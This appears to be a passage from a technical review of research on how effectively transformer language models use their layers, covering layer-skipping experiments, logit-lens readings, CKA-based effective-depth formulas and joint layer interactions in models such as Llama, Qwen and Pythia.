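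But errors also affect scores on some tests more than others. On MMLU, the model can become much less confident and still be right, as long as it gives the correct letter a higher probability than the other three. On GSM8K, one wrong token can spoil the rest of a maths solution. Evaluators usually score HellaSwag by the probability of each complete ending, so small errors on many tokens can add up. The immediate drops in GSM8K and HellaSwag scores may therefore partly reflect the same general damage as the rising loss on ordinary text.

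### Whether the second half computes anything new

Csordás and colleagues tested how layers depend on each other by skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much every later layer's writes to the residual stream changed. They worked mostly with the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and maths problems from GSM8K. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later writes considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the output about as much. The late layers therefore matter for the prediction, even though they seem to work largely independently of each other.

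In another version, the researchers skipped a layer only at earlier positions in a text and measured the effect on later tokens. Layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. Some decline with depth is unavoidable, because a layer's output can reach later positions only through later attention layers, but that can't easily explain the sharp drop near the middle. Logit lens predictions begin to approach the model's final prediction at about the same depth, and the researchers conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the current token.

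"Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?" also tested whether harder problems use more layers. Across maths problems of different difficulty and questions that require different numbers of reasoning steps, with 20 examples at each level, the average depth of the layers that influenced later tokens did not increase with difficulty. Linear maps trained from Qwen2.5 1.5B to Qwen2.5 14B worked best between layers at the same relative depth, so the deeper model seems to spread similar computation over more layers.

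*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found similar signs of underused depth in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including instruction-tuned versions and versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It relies on the logit lens and on the similarity between what each layer adds to the residual stream and the stream itself, and calls for more robust measures.

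These findings are consistent with the second half computing something new, because late layers can be independent of each other and still combine information from the first half in new ways. In Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, MLPs in layers 28 to 35 of 36 turn a concept and a language into a word that the residual stream didn't yet favour.

Late layers can also build on each other's results, as they did in one calculation in a different model, Claude Opus 4.5. The Jacobian lens showed the calculation's two intermediate results one after the other in the second half of the network, and patching confirmed that both affected the computation there.

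Late layers can appear independent even though self-repair requires them to respond to an ablation, possibly because researchers measure different things in the two cases. Suppose a late MLP's write has a length of 10, and an ablation changes its contribution to the answer's logit from −1.5 to −0.3. If the unembedding reads the answer from a direction of length one, the write needs to change by only 1.2, or 12 per cent of its length, to restore 1.2 of the lost logit.

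The fixed depth also doesn't seem to follow from the transformer architecture alone. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on maths problems, and these models used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation. Fine-tuning a Llama model on such problems mostly failed to produce this pattern. The way a model learns may therefore affect how it uses its layers.

### Why effective depth looks so small

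Gahtan and colleagues show that one way of counting a model's distinct layers gives a very low number even when every layer writes something new. They compare the residual streams of two layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when both layers arrange a set of texts in the same way and 0 when the arrangements are unrelated. If ρ(k) is the average CKA between layers k apart, the effective depth of a model with L layers is

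D = L / (1 + 2 · Σ_k (1 − k/L) · ρ(k))

where k runs from 1 to L − 1. D equals L if the streams at different layers are unrelated, and 1 if they are all the same.

But each layer adds to what is already there, so the streams can't be unrelated. Suppose every layer writes a vector of similar size that has nothing in common with the other writes. The stream after layer 32 then still contains everything that was there after layer 16, and their CKA is 16/32, or 0.5. For layers 31 and 32 it is about 0.97. With completely new writes at every layer, the formula gives

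D = 2L / (L + 1)

which is always below 2. A 32-layer model would have an effective depth of 1.94, even though none of its layers repeats another.

Gahtan and colleagues measured the effective depth of 16 models from the Pythia, OLMo-2, Qwen3.5, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The models with at least 7 billion parameters have 32 to 64 layers, but their effective depths were between 1.15 and 2.30. Models with random weights had effective depths in the same low range, so most of the gap between the number of layers and the effective depth comes from adding up the layers' writes, not from anything the models learned.

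Fifteen of the 16 models were still 20 to 44 per cent below the value for completely new writes. The researchers attribute most of this gap to similarities between the writes of different layers. This similarity may indicate some redundancy, but two writes can be similar overall and differ in the small component that decides between two answers.

Researchers also can't use the measure to choose which layers to remove. Gahtan and colleagues found that Men and colleagues' score was better at ranking individual layers for removal. Even a score for single layers can be misleading, though. If a layer adds a write of length 1 at right angles to a stream of length 10, the cosine similarity between the stream before and after is 0.995. The layer then seems almost irrelevant, but its write may be what moves the correct token into first place.

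### What layers compute only together

In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) measure directly how much one layer's write depends on another's. If g_i(h) is the total write of layer i when it reads the stream h, the joint part of two layers i and j, with i before j, is

δ_ij(h) = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

The first term is what layer j writes after layer i has changed the stream, and the second is what layer j would write if layer i were missing. If layer j adds 3.0 along some direction with layer i in place and 1.0 without it, the joint part is 2.0 along that direction. If layer j writes the same thing either way, the joint part is zero. For three or more layers, Kim and Lim also subtract everything that smaller groups of those layers account for.

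They applied this to groups of two to six neighbouring layers in seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families. Because writes can grow during training, they divided the length of the joint part by the length of the last layer's actual write. This ratio rose during training for all 35 combinations of model and group size. In Pythia-1.4B, it rose from 0.35 to 0.58 for pairs of layers and from 0.02 to 1.23 for groups of six. The ratio can exceed 1 because it isn't a share of the write.

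Kim and Lim then subtracted the joint part from the stream just after the last layer in the group. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place. Subtracting the joint part did more damage in all 35 combinations, but the size of the difference varied widely. The table shows the factor by which perplexity increased in four of the models.

| Model | Pairs, joint part | Pairs, random vector | Groups of three, joint part | Groups of three, random vector |
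|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 11.8 | 3.5 | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.6 | 3.0 | 809 | 2.0 |
| OLMo-1B | 218 | 18.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Amber-7B | 2.3 | 1.20 | 1.8 | 1.05 |

Subtracting the joint part for a pair of layers has the same effect as running them in parallel, so that both read the same stream and neither responds to the other. Perplexity rises as a result, which is good evidence that models rely on the order of at least some layers and that layers don't all make independent corrections.

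The random vector is a fairly weak control, however. The joint part comes from a real write, so it probably lies in directions that affect later layers, while a random direction may have little effect on them. Subtracting almost any piece of a real write might therefore do more damage than subtracting a random vector. A better control would be an equally long piece of the same layer's write that doesn't depend on the earlier layers. Kim and Lim also point out that their method puts layers in situations that never occur in normal use and doesn't cover most interactions between distant layers.

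These results seem to contradict the claim that layers in the second half hardly build on each other, but depth may explain most of the difference. In Pythia-410M, the joint part was strongest shortly after the first layers, and the table doesn't separate early groups from late ones. Kim and Lim also removed whole blocks of layers without fine-tuning. In Pythia-6.9B, removing layers 3 to 6 raised perplexity from 19.3 to 8,146, while removing layers 26 to 29 raised it to only 38.8. This fits the idea that early layers depend heavily on each other and late layers much less.

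Even so, doubling the perplexity halves the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens, so those four late layers do contribute to the prediction. The pattern also doesn't hold for Amber-7B, where removing layers 26 to 29 raised perplexity from 11.0 to 49.9, while removing layers 7 to 10 raised it to 34.8. The residual streams across the late block were more similar by CKA, so choosing layers by similarity would have removed the block whose loss raised perplexity more.
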